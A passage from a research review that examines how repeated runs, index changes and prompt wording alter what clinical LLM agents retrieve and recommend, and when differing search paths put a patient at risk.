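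The search index is a less likely cause of this variation than many engineers assume. Comparing a question with every vector in a large store is slow, so most systems use approximate nearest-neighbour search, which examines only the most promising part of the store. Some of these methods make random choices when they build the index. Wang, Tallent and colleagues (2025), in *On The Reproducibility Limitations of RAG Systems*, built six kinds of index five times each and ran the same queries on them. With fixed seeds, every index returned the same documents in the same order each time, including on GPUs and across four linked machines. Fixing the seed helps here because an index rebuilt with new random choices could return different items.

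When Wang and colleagues added 1,980 documents to a store of 7,920, about 20% of the original top 50 results dropped out, and the rest kept their order. The new documents made up 20% of the enlarged store, so this is roughly what one would expect if they were as relevant as the old ones. A patient's record also grows during a hospital stay, and a nursing note filed between two runs can push an older note out of the top 50.

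Replacing the embedding model changed the results much more. Any two of the three models tested shared only 43% to 54% of their top 50 documents. The documents were general web passages, so the exact figures may not hold for clinical notes. Still, a routine update to the embedding model could change the evidence retrieved for many patients at once, even if the agent itself stayed the same.

### Small differences over many steps

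If two runs on the same patient have a 98% chance of making the same choice at each step, and the steps are independent, the chance that both follow the same 20-step path is 0.98 to the power of 20, or about 67%. Over 60 steps, GSEM's limit, it is about 30%.

Assuming that disagreements at different steps are independent can make the estimated share of identical paths too high or too low. Imagine 100 pairs of runs with 20 steps each, in which 40 of the 2,000 step comparisons, or 2%, are disagreements. If each disagreement falls in a different pair, 60 pairs have identical paths. If all 40 fall in two pairs that differ at every step, 98 pairs have identical paths. Agreement on 98% of steps is therefore compatible with anything from 60% to 98% identical paths.

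In real searches, the share of identical paths is probably towards the higher end. One early difference changes what the model reads next, so disagreements cluster in the same pairs of runs. They also cluster in difficult cases, while a simple case may follow the same path every time. But some runs diverge briefly and rejoin, for example when both open the same notes in a different order, and these scattered disagreements lower the share. A tester can avoid the assumption by taking the pairs that matched at every earlier step and measuring what share of them also match at the next. Multiplying these shares gives the exact proportion of identical paths.

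Runs are also probably more likely to diverge at some steps than at others. Yagubyan (2026), in *How Consistent Are LLM Agents?*, ran six models ten times each on 19 office tasks, such as finding an email and scheduling a meeting, at a temperature of 1. When two runs differed, the first difference came within the first two tool calls 60% of the time. This is only limited evidence that early steps are less stable, because many of the tasks needed just two or three calls, which left little room for a later difference.

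Yagubyan's other main result, which is more relevant to retrieval, is that repeated runs agreed more on which tools to use, and in what order, than on what to type into them. On a scale from 0 to 1, average similarity was 0.87 for the tool sequence and 0.69 for the inputs. An agent with a single search tool could follow the same tool sequence on every run and still search for "allergy" on one run and "pneumonia" on the next. Differences in inputs did not predict failure in Yagubyan's tasks, partly because the simulated tools tolerated small variations such as "alice" for "Alice". A keyword search through hospital notes tolerates less variation.

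### A deployed search agent

The largest direct measurement of retrieval comes from outside medicine. Gupta, Bhatia and Li (2026), in *Agentic Systems Need Multi-Run Evaluation*, studied an Adobe agent that answers questions about the company's products. They knew which documentation page held the answer to each of 739 questions, and they ran every question ten times with the same model, tools, documents and settings.

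On an average run, the agent retrieved the right page for 61.5% of questions. It found the page at least once in ten runs for 69.4% of questions and on all ten runs for only 50.9%. For about 137 questions, it found the page on some runs and missed it on others.

For most questions, the agent found the page on all ten runs or on none. The outcome varied between runs for the other 18.5% of questions, and for those the agent found the page on about 57% of runs. The overall success rate of 61.5% doesn't show which questions are unstable. If every run of every question had that same independent chance of success, almost no question would succeed ten times out of ten. If a clinical agent behaves the same way, searches would be stable for most patients and very unstable for a minority.

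Gupta and colleagues then compared the ten runs of each question in pairs, which gave 45 pairs per question and 33,255 in total. They used a language model to pick out the pairs whose answers had different meanings, which were 8,092, or about a quarter. For each of these pairs, they found the first step at which the two runs behaved differently.

| First difference between two runs | Share of pairs with different answers |
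|---|---|
| Retrieval (number, type or content of searches) | 43.9% |
| Writing the answer, after matching searches | 18.0% |
| Written reasoning before or after a search | 17.0% |
| One run took extra steps | 12.2% |
| Choice of tools or document collections | 5.9% |
| Other | 3.0% |

Nearly half of the retrieval differences, 20.1% of all the pairs, came from how many searches the model chose to run in parallel in the first round. For a question about administrator reports, one run made four searches, including one on audit logs, and another made three narrower ones. It seems a designer could set this number in advance, although Gupta and colleagues have not tested whether doing so would help.

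The 43.9% figure covers only pairs that ended in different answers, so it does not show how often retrieval differs overall. An early difference is also not necessarily the reason the answers differ. The boundaries between the categories depend on cut-offs for how similar two searches must be to count as the same, and the study did not vary these cut-offs.

Some contradictions would have remained even with stable retrieval. In 185 pairs of runs, the agent followed matching steps both times but made conflicting factual claims. When asked what a development sandbox is, for example, it said in one run that production sandboxes cannot be reset and in another that they can be reset "with caution".

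Gupta and colleagues compared the agent, which can search repeatedly, with a simpler system that searches once and then answers. On an average run, the agent found the right page 61.5% of the time and the simpler system 61.8%. A language model judge rated the agent's answers as much more complete, but found that the retrieved documents supported 82.9% of the claims in those answers, compared with 95.7% for the simpler system.

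### Orders in a simulated hospital system

Bellibatlu and colleagues ran the closest equivalent in a clinical setting, using MedAgentBench, a benchmark in which an agent reads patient records and orders tests, drugs and referrals. The benchmark's server supplies the records but never carries out the orders. The team selected 50 tasks that can involve writing to the record and ran each task five times with each of two small open models at each of two temperatures, for 1,000 runs in total.

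| Tasks in which the five runs differed | Qwen3-4B at 0.05 | Qwen3-4B at 0.7 | Llama-3.1-8B at 0.05 | Llama-3.1-8B at 0.7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sequence of steps | 28 of 50 | 49 of 50 | 35 of 50 | 50 of 50 |
| Orders, in any respect | 3 of 20 | 10 of 20 | 11 of 21 | 43 of 43 |
| An order on some runs and none on others | 0 of 20 | 4 of 20 | 1 of 21 | 26 of 43 |
| Clinical content of the order | 0 of 20 | 0 of 20 | 0 of 21 | 28 of 43 |

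The last three rows count only the tasks in which the model placed an order at least once. The top row is the closest measure of path variability, because the steps include the agent's searches of the record. Even at a temperature of 0.05, more than half of the tasks had at least one run that took different steps. In the tasks where runs differed, they often diverged at the first step: in 12 of 28 tasks for Qwen and 27 of 35 for Llama at the low temperature, and in 40 of 49 for Qwen and 50 of 50 for Llama at the higher one.

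Most of these differences did not affect the clinical content of an order. At 0.05, the orders differed mainly in the address the agent sent them to or in the label attached to a code. But when Bellibatlu and colleagues sent the same referral to two such addresses on a real copy of the record server, the server created the order at one and rejected it at the other, while the benchmark reports success to the agent in both cases.

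At 0.7, Llama's orders changed in substance. On one task, it recorded the same blood pressure reading in three ways: "118/77" under the systolic code, 118 under the diastolic code, and 77 under the diastolic code. On another, one run ordered a gram of magnesium and another filed an observation. The missing orders are harder to interpret because some tasks call for an order only if a test result is low or old, so placing none can be correct.

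Raising the temperature increased the differences in both models, but part of Llama's increase came from tasks in which it had placed no orders at the lower temperature. It placed orders in 43 tasks at the higher temperature and only 21 at the lower one. Among the 20 tasks with orders at both temperatures, ten became inconsistent and none became consistent. Qwen's entire increase came from referral tasks.

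These models also performed poorly, passing between 18% and 31% of their runs. Bellibatlu and colleagues report that no task passed all five runs with substantively different orders. Two tasks passed every time with differing orders, but only the label changed, for example from "Orthopaedic surgical referral" to "Orthopedic surgery referral". The experiment therefore shows that weak agents fail inconsistently, but not that an agent that gets a case right every time would still treat the patient differently from run to run.

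### A frontier model on hospital records

Wu and colleagues tested much stronger models. Their agent, ClinSeekAgent, starts with a patient's identifier and a question, such as which drug the patient will receive next. It has 16 tools for searching the record and six for analysing chest X-rays, and it can work for up to 200 rounds but usually needs five to ten. The researchers compared the agent with the same model answering from evidence that a fixed rule had selected in advance. For the text questions, this evidence was up to 100 events from the previous 24 hours.

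Answers were scored with F1, which runs from 0 to 100 and falls when an answer includes wrong items or omits right ones. On 1,800 text questions, Claude Opus 5 scored 63.9 as an agent and 61.7 with pre-selected evidence, while GPT-5.6 Sol scored 59.3 and 57.8. On 989 questions that also involved X-rays, Opus 5 scored 68.8 and 66.5, and Sol scored 62.5 and 60.0. Older models benefited less consistently from working as agents, and Claude Opus 4.6 did slightly worse that way on the text questions. LLM-guided retrieval did better here than in the Stanford comparison, where agents did no better than simpler methods, perhaps because these agents could write database queries and were not limited to a keyword filter.

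The gain seems to depend on letting the model react to what it reads. When Wu and colleagues made the agent issue all its searches at once, Opus lost 5.4 points on text questions and 6.1 on those with X-rays, and Sol lost 1.7 and 1.4. In one case, the first round of searches found a blood thinner and an order for a CT scan. The agent then retrieved the scan report, which showed a large brain bleed, and predicted the drug that reverses the blood thinner. When limited to a single round, it never saw the report and predicted a blood thinner that the bleed made dangerous. However, Sol scored 59.6 on the text questions when it received as much of the full record as would fit in its prompt, slightly better than it did as an agent.

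To see whether these differences were stable, Wu and colleagues ran Sol five times in both modes.

| GPT-5.6 Sol, five runs | Text, agent | Text, pre-selected | With X-rays, agent | With X-rays, pre-selected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average F1 | 59.4 | 57.4 | 62.4 | 59.7 |
| Standard deviation between runs | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.4 | 0.3 |
| Questions with the same score every time | 80.9% | 84.5% | 70.5% | 73.4% |
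| Questions with the same answer every time | 70.8% | 74.9% | 29.7% | 41.6% |

The overall score varied little between runs. Its standard deviation was at most 0.4 points, and the widest range, for the agent on questions with X-rays, was 61.9 to 62.9. Yet on 29% of the text questions, the agent's five answers were not all the same. The average can stay steady while answers for individual patients change because, with so many questions, the ones that improve on a given run largely cancel out the ones that get worse.

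The model changed its answer on 25% of the text questions even when it had the same pre-selected evidence every time. Letting it search raised that by about four percentage points. The increase could come from different evidence, longer reasoning, or both, but the comparison suggests that fixing the retrieval path would have left much of the variation in answers.

The figures for questions with X-rays look far worse, much of it because of wording. Many of those answers are free text, which Wu and colleagues convert into standard labels before scoring, so two answers can mean the same thing and still count as different. The row for identical scores avoids this problem, and there the gap between the agent and pre-selected evidence shrinks from about 12 points to 3. But that row can count different answers as the same, since two different wrong answers can both score zero. The agent probably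 gave the same answer every time on somewhere between 30% and 70% of X-ray questions.

Free text varies in this way even when a model does no searching. Buskila ran five small models ten times each on 100 medical questions at a temperature of 0.2. Depending on the model and the question set, between 76% and 99% of the answers were unique, but their average similarity in meaning was 0.94 to 0.97 out of 1. Buskila cautions that automatic similarity scores like these start from a high baseline. A high average therefore does not rule out an occasional contradiction like the one about the sandboxes.

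### From small models to large ones

The small models' rates are not reliable estimates for a frontier model. Some of the failures Bellibatlu and colleagues recorded were mechanical, such as an order lost because the model repeatedly wrote it in a broken format. A newer version of MedAgentBench gives agents tools that build the request for them, and GPT-4.1 passed 91% of its tasks. Bellibatlu and colleagues accept that a frontier model might show none of the differences they found.

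Compression does not seem to fully explain the inconsistency. Both models ran in a 4-bit format to fit on an ordinary GPU. When Bellibatlu and colleagues repeated the Qwen runs at temperature 0.7 in a more precise 8-bit format, the ten tasks that had been inconsistent were inconsistent again. The agent no longer sent orders to different addresses, but it left out the order on some runs in all ten tasks, compared with four in the 4-bit runs.

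A stronger model still samples tokens at random and shares a server with other users. It should favor the right choice more strongly when there clearly is one, but many search decisions have several reasonable options. For example, "allergy", "reaction" and "penicillin" are all sensible first searches, and a better model has no strong reason to prefer the same one every time. Yagubyan's results fit this view. The six models differed significantly in how consistently they chose tools, with Llama 3.3 70B well behind the commercial models, but not in how consistently they filled in search terms and other details.

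A frontier model would probably lose or garble fewer orders, but its searches would probably still vary. The prediction about searches is partly a guess, because Wu and colleagues measured how often Sol's answers agreed, not how often its searches did. They have promised to publish the raw outputs of all their runs. If those include the searches, other researchers could count how often five runs on the same patient retrieved the same evidence.

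## How much does wording change what is retrieved and recommended?

Every comparison of repeated runs so far used the same text each time. In a hospital the text changes too, because doctors describe the same patient differently, developers edit prompts, and an agent that writes its own searches can word the same search in several ways.

### Where wording enters a search

The developer's instructions tell the model how to search and when to stop. They apply to every patient, so a small edit could change the agent's search path for thousands of them. For example, "stop when you have enough evidence" and "stop when nothing important is missing" mean nearly the same thing, but the second might lead the agent to keep searching the record of the woman with pneumonia after it has found her earlier chest infection.

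The search query is the text the model writes for its search tool. The nurse's old note records a swollen face after penicillin but may not use the word "allergy". If it doesn't, a keyword search for "allergy" would miss the note, while a search for "penicillin" would find it.

A clinician's or patient's description of the case can change the retrieval path before the model makes any choice. GSEM's code picks the starting experiences partly by matching medical terms from the description and partly by comparing embeddings. Han and colleagues instructed the model that wrote the memory to use guideline-style terms and avoid informal wording. A description that says "chest infection" or "CAP" may therefore share fewer terms with the stored experiences than one that says "pneumonia".

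Embeddings should make up for some of this. When Han and colleagues switched off the embedding route, correct answers on the 148 treatment cases fell from 140 to 124, compared with a fall to 137 when they switched off term matching instead. The starting points clearly matter to the answer, but the cases kept their original wording, so the experiment doesn't measure how much rewording would change those starting points.

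The three texts also affect one another, because the model writes its query after reading the instructions and the description. To find out which text caused a change, a tester has to vary one and hold the others fixed.

### Rewording the patient's description

*Sense and Sensitivity* (Gourabathina, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), the largest test of this kind, measures how rewording the description of a case changes the advice, with no retrieval involved. It uses 1,954 cases, including patients' posts on Reddit, messages from cancer patients and exam-style vignettes. GPT-4o rewrote them in up to four ways, by swapping the patient's gender, removing it, making the tone more expressive or making it more uncertain. With the originals, there were 6,232 scenarios. The changes in tone were small. For example, the expressive version of a post about arms that hurt after sneezing only adds the word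 "really".

Five models answered three yes-or-no questions about each scenario: whether the patient could manage at home, whether they should come in, and whether they needed a test or referral. Ten physicians answered the same questions for 2,454 of the scenarios, giving 7,356 annotations. The majority view of three physicians on the original wording counted as the correct answer.

Because a rewrite might accidentally change the clinical content, Gourabathina and colleagues repeated the analysis on only the cases where the physicians' majority advice stayed the same after the rewrite.

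| Who answered | Accuracy on the original wording (%) | Change after rewriting, where physicians' majority advice was stable (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Physicians | 90.5 | +0.8 |
| GPT-4o | 91.7 | −3.6 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 89.7 | −3.5 |
| MedGemma-27B | 74.2 | −1.3 |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 89.9 | −13.0 |
| DeepSeek-R1-32B | 78.1 | −14.2 |

The middle column includes more than the stable cases. The DeepSeek row also contains a mistake somewhere, because its losses on the three questions (0.7, 12.5 and 19.5 points) average 10.9, not 14.2.

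GPT-4o and Qwen started within two points of each other in accuracy, but Qwen's accuracy fell more than three times as much when the wording changed. A model's accuracy on one wording is therefore a poor guide to its accuracy on another. As with GSEM's totals, these drops can understate how many answers changed.

Gourabathina and colleagues kept only the cases where the physicians' majority had not changed, so the physicians' accuracy could hardly have fallen. This restriction makes for a fair test of the models, but it means the physicians' +0.8 can't show that physicians are steadier than models.

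The full results are more mixed. On whether the patient should come in, physicians' accuracy fell from 94.0% with the original wording to 87.8% with the expressive tone, while GPT-4o's fell from 96.4% to 80.5%. On whether the patient could manage at home, physicians' accuracy fell by 6.9 points and GPT-4o's by 4.7. These comparisons are rough because the original-wording figures cover all four sources, but only two were rewritten in different tones. The physicians' own votes also defined the correct answers for the original wording, which raises their score on that wording.

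Two of the four rewrites involve gender, and swapping a patient's gender changes a fact about the patient. The team had removed cases that mentioned pregnancy, reproductive organs and similar topics, but gender can still matter to a diagnosis. The averages in the table therefore mix sensitivity to wording alone with sensitivity to the patient's gender.

MedGemma's small loss is also a weak reason to recommend it. It scored 74.2% on these questions, while giving the most common answer every time would have scored about 84% to 85%. A model's answers can be stable because they depend little on the details of the case, even the ones that matter.

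All five models date from 2024 or 2025 and are older than those now in use. The gap between GPT-4o and the two weakest performers under rewriting suggests that sensitivity depends heavily on the model, so the figures are weak evidence of how a current model would behave. More recent models have been tested with changes to a question's framing and to the developer's instructions, but these differ from changes in a patient's tone.

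### Stable advice and repetitive advice

In an earlier paper from the same group, *The MedPerturb Dataset*, Gourabathina, Hao and colleagues (2025) gave 800 versions of clinical cases to four models and 36 medical students. They concluded that changes in gender and style affected the models more than the students.

They based this on mutual information, a measure of how well an answer to the original case predicts the answer to the rewritten one. But mutual information also depends on how varied the answers are. A model that recommends home care in 2% of cases and gives the same answers after every rewrite would score only 0.14 bits, the maximum for answers that uneven. A student who recommends home care in half the cases and reverses one decision in five after the rewrite would score 0.28 bits.

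The models in this experiment almost never recommended home care and almost always recommended a test or referral. Their low scores could come from giving nearly the same answer to everyone, so the scores don't establish that the models were more sensitive to wording than the students.

Changing the format produced the opposite pattern. GPT-4 rewrote exam-style cases as conversations between a doctor and a patient, then summarized what the patient had said. The students recommended home care over 30% more often after reading the summaries, while the models' recommendations changed little. This is some evidence that models are not sensitive to every change of presentation, though a model that nearly always orders tests has little room to change its recommendations. The students may also have been responding sensibly to the loss of details from the original cases in the conversations or summaries.

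Specialized training on medical text does not seem to solve the problem. In *Same Patient, Different Words, Different Diagnosis?*, Alkaeed, Qayyum and colleagues (2026) generated ten candidate rewordings of each of 200 medical questions. They kept a rewording only if another model judged that it and the original logically implied each other. They then refined the set with a language model and had a clinical expert audit it. This check is stricter than asking whether physicians' advice stayed the same.

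A comparison of 16 open models paired medical models with general ones of the same family and size. Some of the medical models were among the most stable, but medical training did not consistently make models more stable. Changes in a model's stated confidence were only weakly related to changes in its answer, so a hospital couldn't rely on low confidence to identify the patients whose advice depends on phrasing.

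### Opposite questions about the same trials

Wording can also change an answer after retrieval has finished. Yun, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *This Treatment Works, Right?*, isolated this effect by giving the model the same evidence each time. For each of 368 systematic reviews (structured summaries of all the trials on a question), they put the abstracts of about five trials into the prompt. They then asked 6,614 pairs of questions, such as "Does X work for Y?" and "Does X not work for Y?"

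Eight models answered, including GPT-5.1 and Claude Sonnet 4.5. Another model judged whether each answer meant that the treatment raised the outcome, lowered it, made no difference to it or had an uncertain effect. As a baseline, Yun and colleagues also asked the positive question twice in identical words.

| Questions compared | Identical wording: same conclusion (%) | Opposite framing: same conclusion (%) |
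|---|---|---|
| All questions in technical language | 76.2 | 72.0 |
| Single questions | 75.4 | 72.4 |
| Conversations of four turns | 78.4 | 70.7 |

Every model gave consistent conclusions less often under opposite framing. But on the full set of technical questions, the conclusions already differed in 23.8% of pairs when nothing had changed, and opposite framing raised this to 28.0%. About 85% of the disagreement would therefore have occurred anyway, though a study without the baseline could have attributed all of it to framing. Some of the disagreement may also come from the judging model, which had to interpret each answer.

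The 4.2-point difference may overstate the effect of rewording, because in some of the pairs one question asks for studies that show a treatment is good and the other asks for studies that show it is harmful. In the positive version of the conversations, the user also reports that a friend did well on the treatment and ends by saying they'll go ahead with it. In the negative version, the friend did badly and the user decides against it. The larger gap of 7.7 points in the conversations therefore reflects persuasion as well as wording.

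Plain language did not make the models more sensitive to framing than technical language, though Yun and colleagues had expected it to. With identical wording, the conclusions matched in 75.5% of pairs for plain questions and 76.1% for the equivalent technical ones. Opposite framing lowered both rates by about four points.

Fixed evidence may explain this. One question about adjuvant radiotherapy and chemotherapy for uterine carcinosarcoma became "Does treatment after surgery work for womb cancer?" A model with the right trials in its prompt can work out which treatment the question means, but an agent that had to find those trials would have much less to search with and might well retrieve different ones. Yun and colleagues mention this limitation, which matters a great deal for clinical agents because stable answers from fixed evidence don't guarantee stable searches.

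### Wording the search query

Some evidence about the search itself comes from ArchEHR-QA 2026, a competition in which programs answer patients' questions from hospital notes. *HealthNLP_Retrievers at ArchEHR-QA 2026* (Hosen, Hussein and colleagues, 2026) describes an entry built around Gemini 2.5 Pro. The model turns the patient's message into a professional query of at most 15 words. It then scores every sentence in the note from 1 to 5 for relevance, and code normally keeps those that score 4 or 5.

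In a side experiment on the development cases, Hosen and colleagues had the model score sentences against the patient's full narrative instead of a short clinical query. It found 74.4% of the sentences in the reference answer, and 50.6% of the sentences it kept belonged there. In the official test, the system found 62.1%, and 58.4% of those it kept belonged. The F1 score was 60.2 in both, but the model kept about 1.5 times as many sentences as the reference answer contained when it used the narrative, compared with about 1.06 times as many in the official test.

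The two results come from different cases, so the query alone may not explain the difference. Still, a difference in this direction makes sense, because a long message mentions more things that a sentence could be relevant to. The results also show why a single accuracy score is a poor summary of a search, since an unnecessary sentence takes up space in the prompt but a missing one could be the only record of an allergy.

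Similarity search handles negation poorly. Alkaeed and colleagues point out that "patient has chest pain" and "patient denies chest pain" can have very similar embeddings. A search for "penicillin allergy" could therefore return dozens of routine notes saying the patient has no known drug allergies. In a long record, these could fill the results and push out the one note describing a swollen face. A search for "facial swelling after antibiotic" might retrieve that note, but the model would have to generate that query.

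Some systems still work well when a question is reworded. *Answering clinicians' questions over trial evidence tables with verifiable, feedback-driven language models* (Roy Choudhury, Roy Chowdhury and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that answers questions from a table of 159 cancer trial records. A language model, Qwen3.8-27B, translates the question into a database query, and the database selects the trials. The system also matches names in the question to values stored in the table.

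Roy Choudhury and colleagues rewrote questions using lower case, brand names for drugs, abbreviations for diseases and shorthand for drug classes. The share of answers that exactly matched the reference changed by between −0.3 and +1.3 points. Typing errors in a clinical term lowered it by 5.9 points. For a busy clinician, misspelling a drug may be a more realistic problem than choosing an unusual synonym.

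This is good evidence that rewording need not matter much when the data are well organised and the query has a fixed form. It does not carry over easily to a walk through a memory graph. A question about phase 3 trials of a named drug has a definite set of matching rows, so two correct database queries will return the same rows however they are written, but a request for "past cases that would help with this patient" has no such set.

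Matching names to stored values may explain the stability, but this is uncertain because removing that step did not lower accuracy on 300 benchmark questions (64.0% without it and 62.0% with it). The step may still help with unusual names, which a general set of questions would not test very well.

Accuracy clearly depended on whether a database query or the model selected the trials. On questions that needed information not stored in the table, replacing the query with selection by the model lowered the F1 score for the derived values from 78.0 to 67.6. The share of questions with every row correct fell from 66.8% to 37.8%. The wording of these questions did not change, so this problem is separate from prompt sensitivity. But it suggests that moving the final selection into a query can improve accuracy and leave fewer choices for wording to influence.

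### Changing the developer's instructions

The developer's instructions can change the query before any search begins. Hosen and colleagues compared two prompts for turning a patient's message into a clinical question, one with examples and one without. With the same patient messages, adding examples raised the overlap in medical concepts between the generated and reference questions from 9.2 to 17.2 on a scale of 0 to 100. Examples give the model new information, so adding them is a bigger change than paraphrasing the prompt.

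Instructions also affect how a model uses the evidence it is given. In *RAG-Stress*, Zhou, Chen and colleagues (2026) gave 15 systems documents in which they had replaced a correct statement with a false one. One set of instructions told the model to treat the documents as the main source of truth, even if they seemed mistaken. The other allowed it to rely on its own knowledge when that conflicted with the documents. The researchers counted how often a model gave the false answer to questions it had answered correctly without documents.

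Across three sets of general-knowledge questions, the instruction to put documents first raised this rate by an average of 10.9 to 13.5 points. Newer models still respond to what a developer writes. On one of the sets, GPT-5.6 adopted the false answer about 20% of the time with that instruction and about 8% with the other instruction, and Claude Opus 4.6 showed a similar difference of about 10 points.

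That isn't a flaw in itself, because the two instructions ask for different behaviour. Zhou and colleagues say that they changed the policy rather than paraphrasing it. For a clinical agent, the choice between the two is difficult. A hospital will usually want the record to override the model's general knowledge, since only the record shows what happened to the patient. But records contain errors, and a model told to trust them will repeat more of those errors.

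The position of the false statement in the text also affected how often models adopted it. Averaged over all the systems, the rate was highest when the statement came near the end and lowest when it came in the middle. With the documents-first instruction on one set of questions, the rates were 37.0% at the end, 31.4% at the beginning and 30.3% in the middle. Two agents could therefore retrieve the same facts but give different advice because the facts appeared in a different order.

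### An experiment on the walk through the graph

None of these studies tests whether rewording the instructions for a graph walk changes the model's path, which is the sensitivity that concerned Han and colleagues. Their paper omits the prompt for the walk, but the published code may contain it. The experiment would be fairly simple to run.

A tester would keep the patient's description, the graph and its scores, the starting experiences and the model version the same across runs. The tester would also need to turn off GSEM's feedback, because otherwise each run would change the graph for the next. The tester would then write perhaps ten versions of the instructions, all with the same four actions and the same stopping rule. Reviewers would check that no version added a new requirement. Adding "Collect relevant warnings", for example, would change the policy if the original didn't mention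 warnings.

The simplest measurement looks at a single step, where the model gets the same current experience and the same five candidates each time and only the instructions change. Suppose that, in the earlier example, new wording lowers the probability of choosing the earlier-recovery experience from 38% to 35%, raises that of the antibiotic-reaction one from 36% to 40%, and lowers that of everything else from 26% to 25%. At a temperature of 1, this means the choice changes in at least 4% of runs. At a temperature of zero, the model would switch from the earlier-recovery experience to the antibiotic-reaction one every time.

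Looking at one step avoids a problem with full walks, where the first difference partly causes the later ones. Full walks are still necessary because some paths separate but end up with the same experiences.

For full walks, the main outcome would be overlap, the number of items that both runs collected divided by the number that at least one run collected. The two pneumonia walks described earlier collected three experiences each and shared only the general one about older patients, so their overlap is one out of five, or 0.2.

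Each version of the instructions would need several runs per patient, because walks can differ even when the wording is identical. If pairs of runs with the same instructions overlapped by 0.80 on average, and pairs with different instructions by 0.65, the effect of wording would be 0.15. Without the 0.80 figure, a tester might attribute the full 0.35 shortfall from perfect overlap to the instructions. Yun and colleagues' baseline of repeated questions serves the same purpose.

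Twenty patients, with ten versions of each and ten runs of each version, would make 2,000 walks. GSEM limits each walk to 60 steps, so the model would make at most 120,000 decisions, and probably far fewer. The walks for one patient are not independent, so the uncertainty should be calculated from the variation between patients. With only twenty patients, the estimate would be rough, and adding patients would improve it more than adding runs.

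Overlap counts every item equally, which is a serious limitation in medicine. Missing one of three similar experiences about pneumonia may make no difference, but missing the only one about antibiotic reactions could be dangerous. The tester should name the essential items for each patient in advance and report how often each version of the instructions leads the model to collect them. A version that leads the model to the antibiotic-reaction experience in 95% of runs is better than one that does so in 60%, even if both have the same average overlap.

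The same design would work for the other two texts. To test the description, the tester would keep the instructions fixed but let the starting experiences change, because the description helps determine them. To test the query, the tester would supply different wordings, rather than have the model write them, and compare the results. Running all three tests on the same patients would show which text changes the search most, and so whether a developer should work first on the prompt, the search tool or the form in which clinicians enter a case.

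## When does a different path put a patient at risk?

Two runs on the same patient can search differently and still lead to the same care. For the woman with pneumonia, the risk depends on whether a different path retrieves different evidence and whether that evidence changes her treatment.

| Outcome of a changed path | Example | Direct harm? |
|---|---|---|
| Same evidence | One run opens the old penicillin note first and another opens it last | No |
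| Different evidence, same decision | Both runs find the note, only one also finds her earlier chest infection, and both recommend the same antibiotic | No |
| Different decisions, both acceptable | Both runs find the note but recommend different antibiotics, each suitable for someone who can't take penicillin | No |
| Different decisions, one harmful | Only one run finds the note, and the other recommends amoxicillin, a type of penicillin | Yes |

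The first three outcomes can still cause problems. If the hospital later has to explain why the agent recommended a particular drug, it will need the original transcript, because rerunning the case may turn up different evidence or even a different drug. When the agent's memory learns from feedback, as GSEM's does, a different path can also change how the agent searches in later patients' cases.

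Shyr, Ren and colleagues (2025) warn in *A statistical framework for evaluating the repeatability and reproducibility* that divergent suggestions for one patient can undermine clinicians' trust and make a tool less useful. A doctor who is given two different antibiotic suggestions on two attempts cannot quickly tell whether both are acceptable or one is dangerous.

Researchers have the same difficulty, because an agreement score does not show which differences matter. *Large language model processing capabilities of ChatGPT 4.0* describes a test in which several GPT-4 accounts each recommended treatment for the same cancer patients. Their agreement, measured by Fleiss' kappa, had a median of 0.51 and ranged from 0.12 to 1, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. In the least consistent cases, the answers differed mainly on whether to use a particular targeted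 drug or enrol the patient in a trial. Either choice might be reasonable, and only a specialist who knew the case could judge. The omitted and altered orders that Bellibatlu and colleagues recorded also need review by a specialist who knows the case.

There is little direct evidence on how often a clinical agent's decision changes when it retrieves different material. A comparison outside medicine suggests that this can happen often. *Bridging Static and Agentic RAG for Taiwanese Historical Question Answering* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tested one model on 120 questions about a historical archive, first with a fixed search procedure and then with the model controlling the search. The average scores were 4.12 and 4.21 out of 5, but the two answers scored differently on 85 questions, with the agent better on 41 and the fixed procedure better on 44. On one question about customs revenue,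 the agent broadened its query, found an unrelated transfer and answered 1,100,000 taels of silver instead of 340,000. Each system was run only once, so some of the 85 differences probably come from chance in the writing or the scoring.

### GSEM's two failure cases

Han and colleagues use two cases to illustrate the danger of bad retrieval. ReMe, a memory system they compared with GSEM, got both cases wrong, while GSEM answered both correctly.

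The first patient was a 50-year-old man with a sarcoma, a soft-tissue cancer, that had spread. After several operations, radiotherapy and two courses of chemotherapy, his tumours had begun to shrink without further treatment. His doctors attributed this to the abscopal effect, in which radiotherapy aimed at one tumour makes others shrink, probably by provoking an immune response. The correct plan was to watch him closely and give no systemic therapy (drugs that act throughout the body) while the tumours kept shrinking.

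ReMe retrieved a lesson about interpreting conflicting clinical data. That lesson applies only when findings conflict, but here the shrinkage was a sign that his immune system was controlling the cancer. ReMe dismissed it as a conflicting finding and recommended starting the drug pazopanib immediately. Han and colleagues call this a boundary failure, because the system used a lesson where it did not apply. GSEM recommended another scan in six to eight weeks, with immunotherapy only if the shrinkage stopped.

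It's less clear that GSEM's memory supplied the right answer. Han and colleagues describe two experiences from its search. One concerns a new deficit in an area treated with radiotherapy, and the other concerns treatment planning for a different type of sarcoma. GSEM may have succeeded partly because it did not retrieve the misleading lesson.

The second patient was a 49-year-old man with severe abdominal injuries and unstable circulation. Surgeons could not repair the head of his pancreas or his duodenum, the first part of the small intestine, and the correct answer included an emergency operation to remove them. ReMe retrieved one lesson about listing the steps of emergency abdominal surgery and another about planning treatment once the diagnoses are known, along with irrelevant ones about dental injuries and bowel disease. The first two seem relevant but don't help with the decision to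 remove the pancreatic head. ReMe's plan was to control the bleeding and delay the pancreatic surgery for 24 to 48 hours. Han and colleagues call this a collaboration failure because the lessons did not combine into useful guidance.

This case is weaker evidence of harm than the first. Damage control surgery, in which surgeons stop the bleeding and postpone reconstruction, is an established approach for unstable trauma patients. The benchmark's answers come from published case reports, and a report of what one team did doesn't prove that a staged operation would have been worse. ReMe's answer might therefore belong with the different but acceptable decisions.

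The two cases show how a varying path could do harm, since a run that happens to retrieve a plausible but inapplicable lesson could end in the same mistake. They don't show whether paths vary, because Han and colleagues give only one answer from each system, and ReMe might retrieve the same unsuitable lessons every time.

### Fixed errors and random errors

Variation is not dangerous in itself, because a system that errs at random need not harm more patients than one that makes equally many errors consistently. An agent that always gives harmful advice on the same 2% of cases would make an expected 20 errors per 1,000 patients, and so would an agent with a 2% chance of giving harmful advice on every run of every case.

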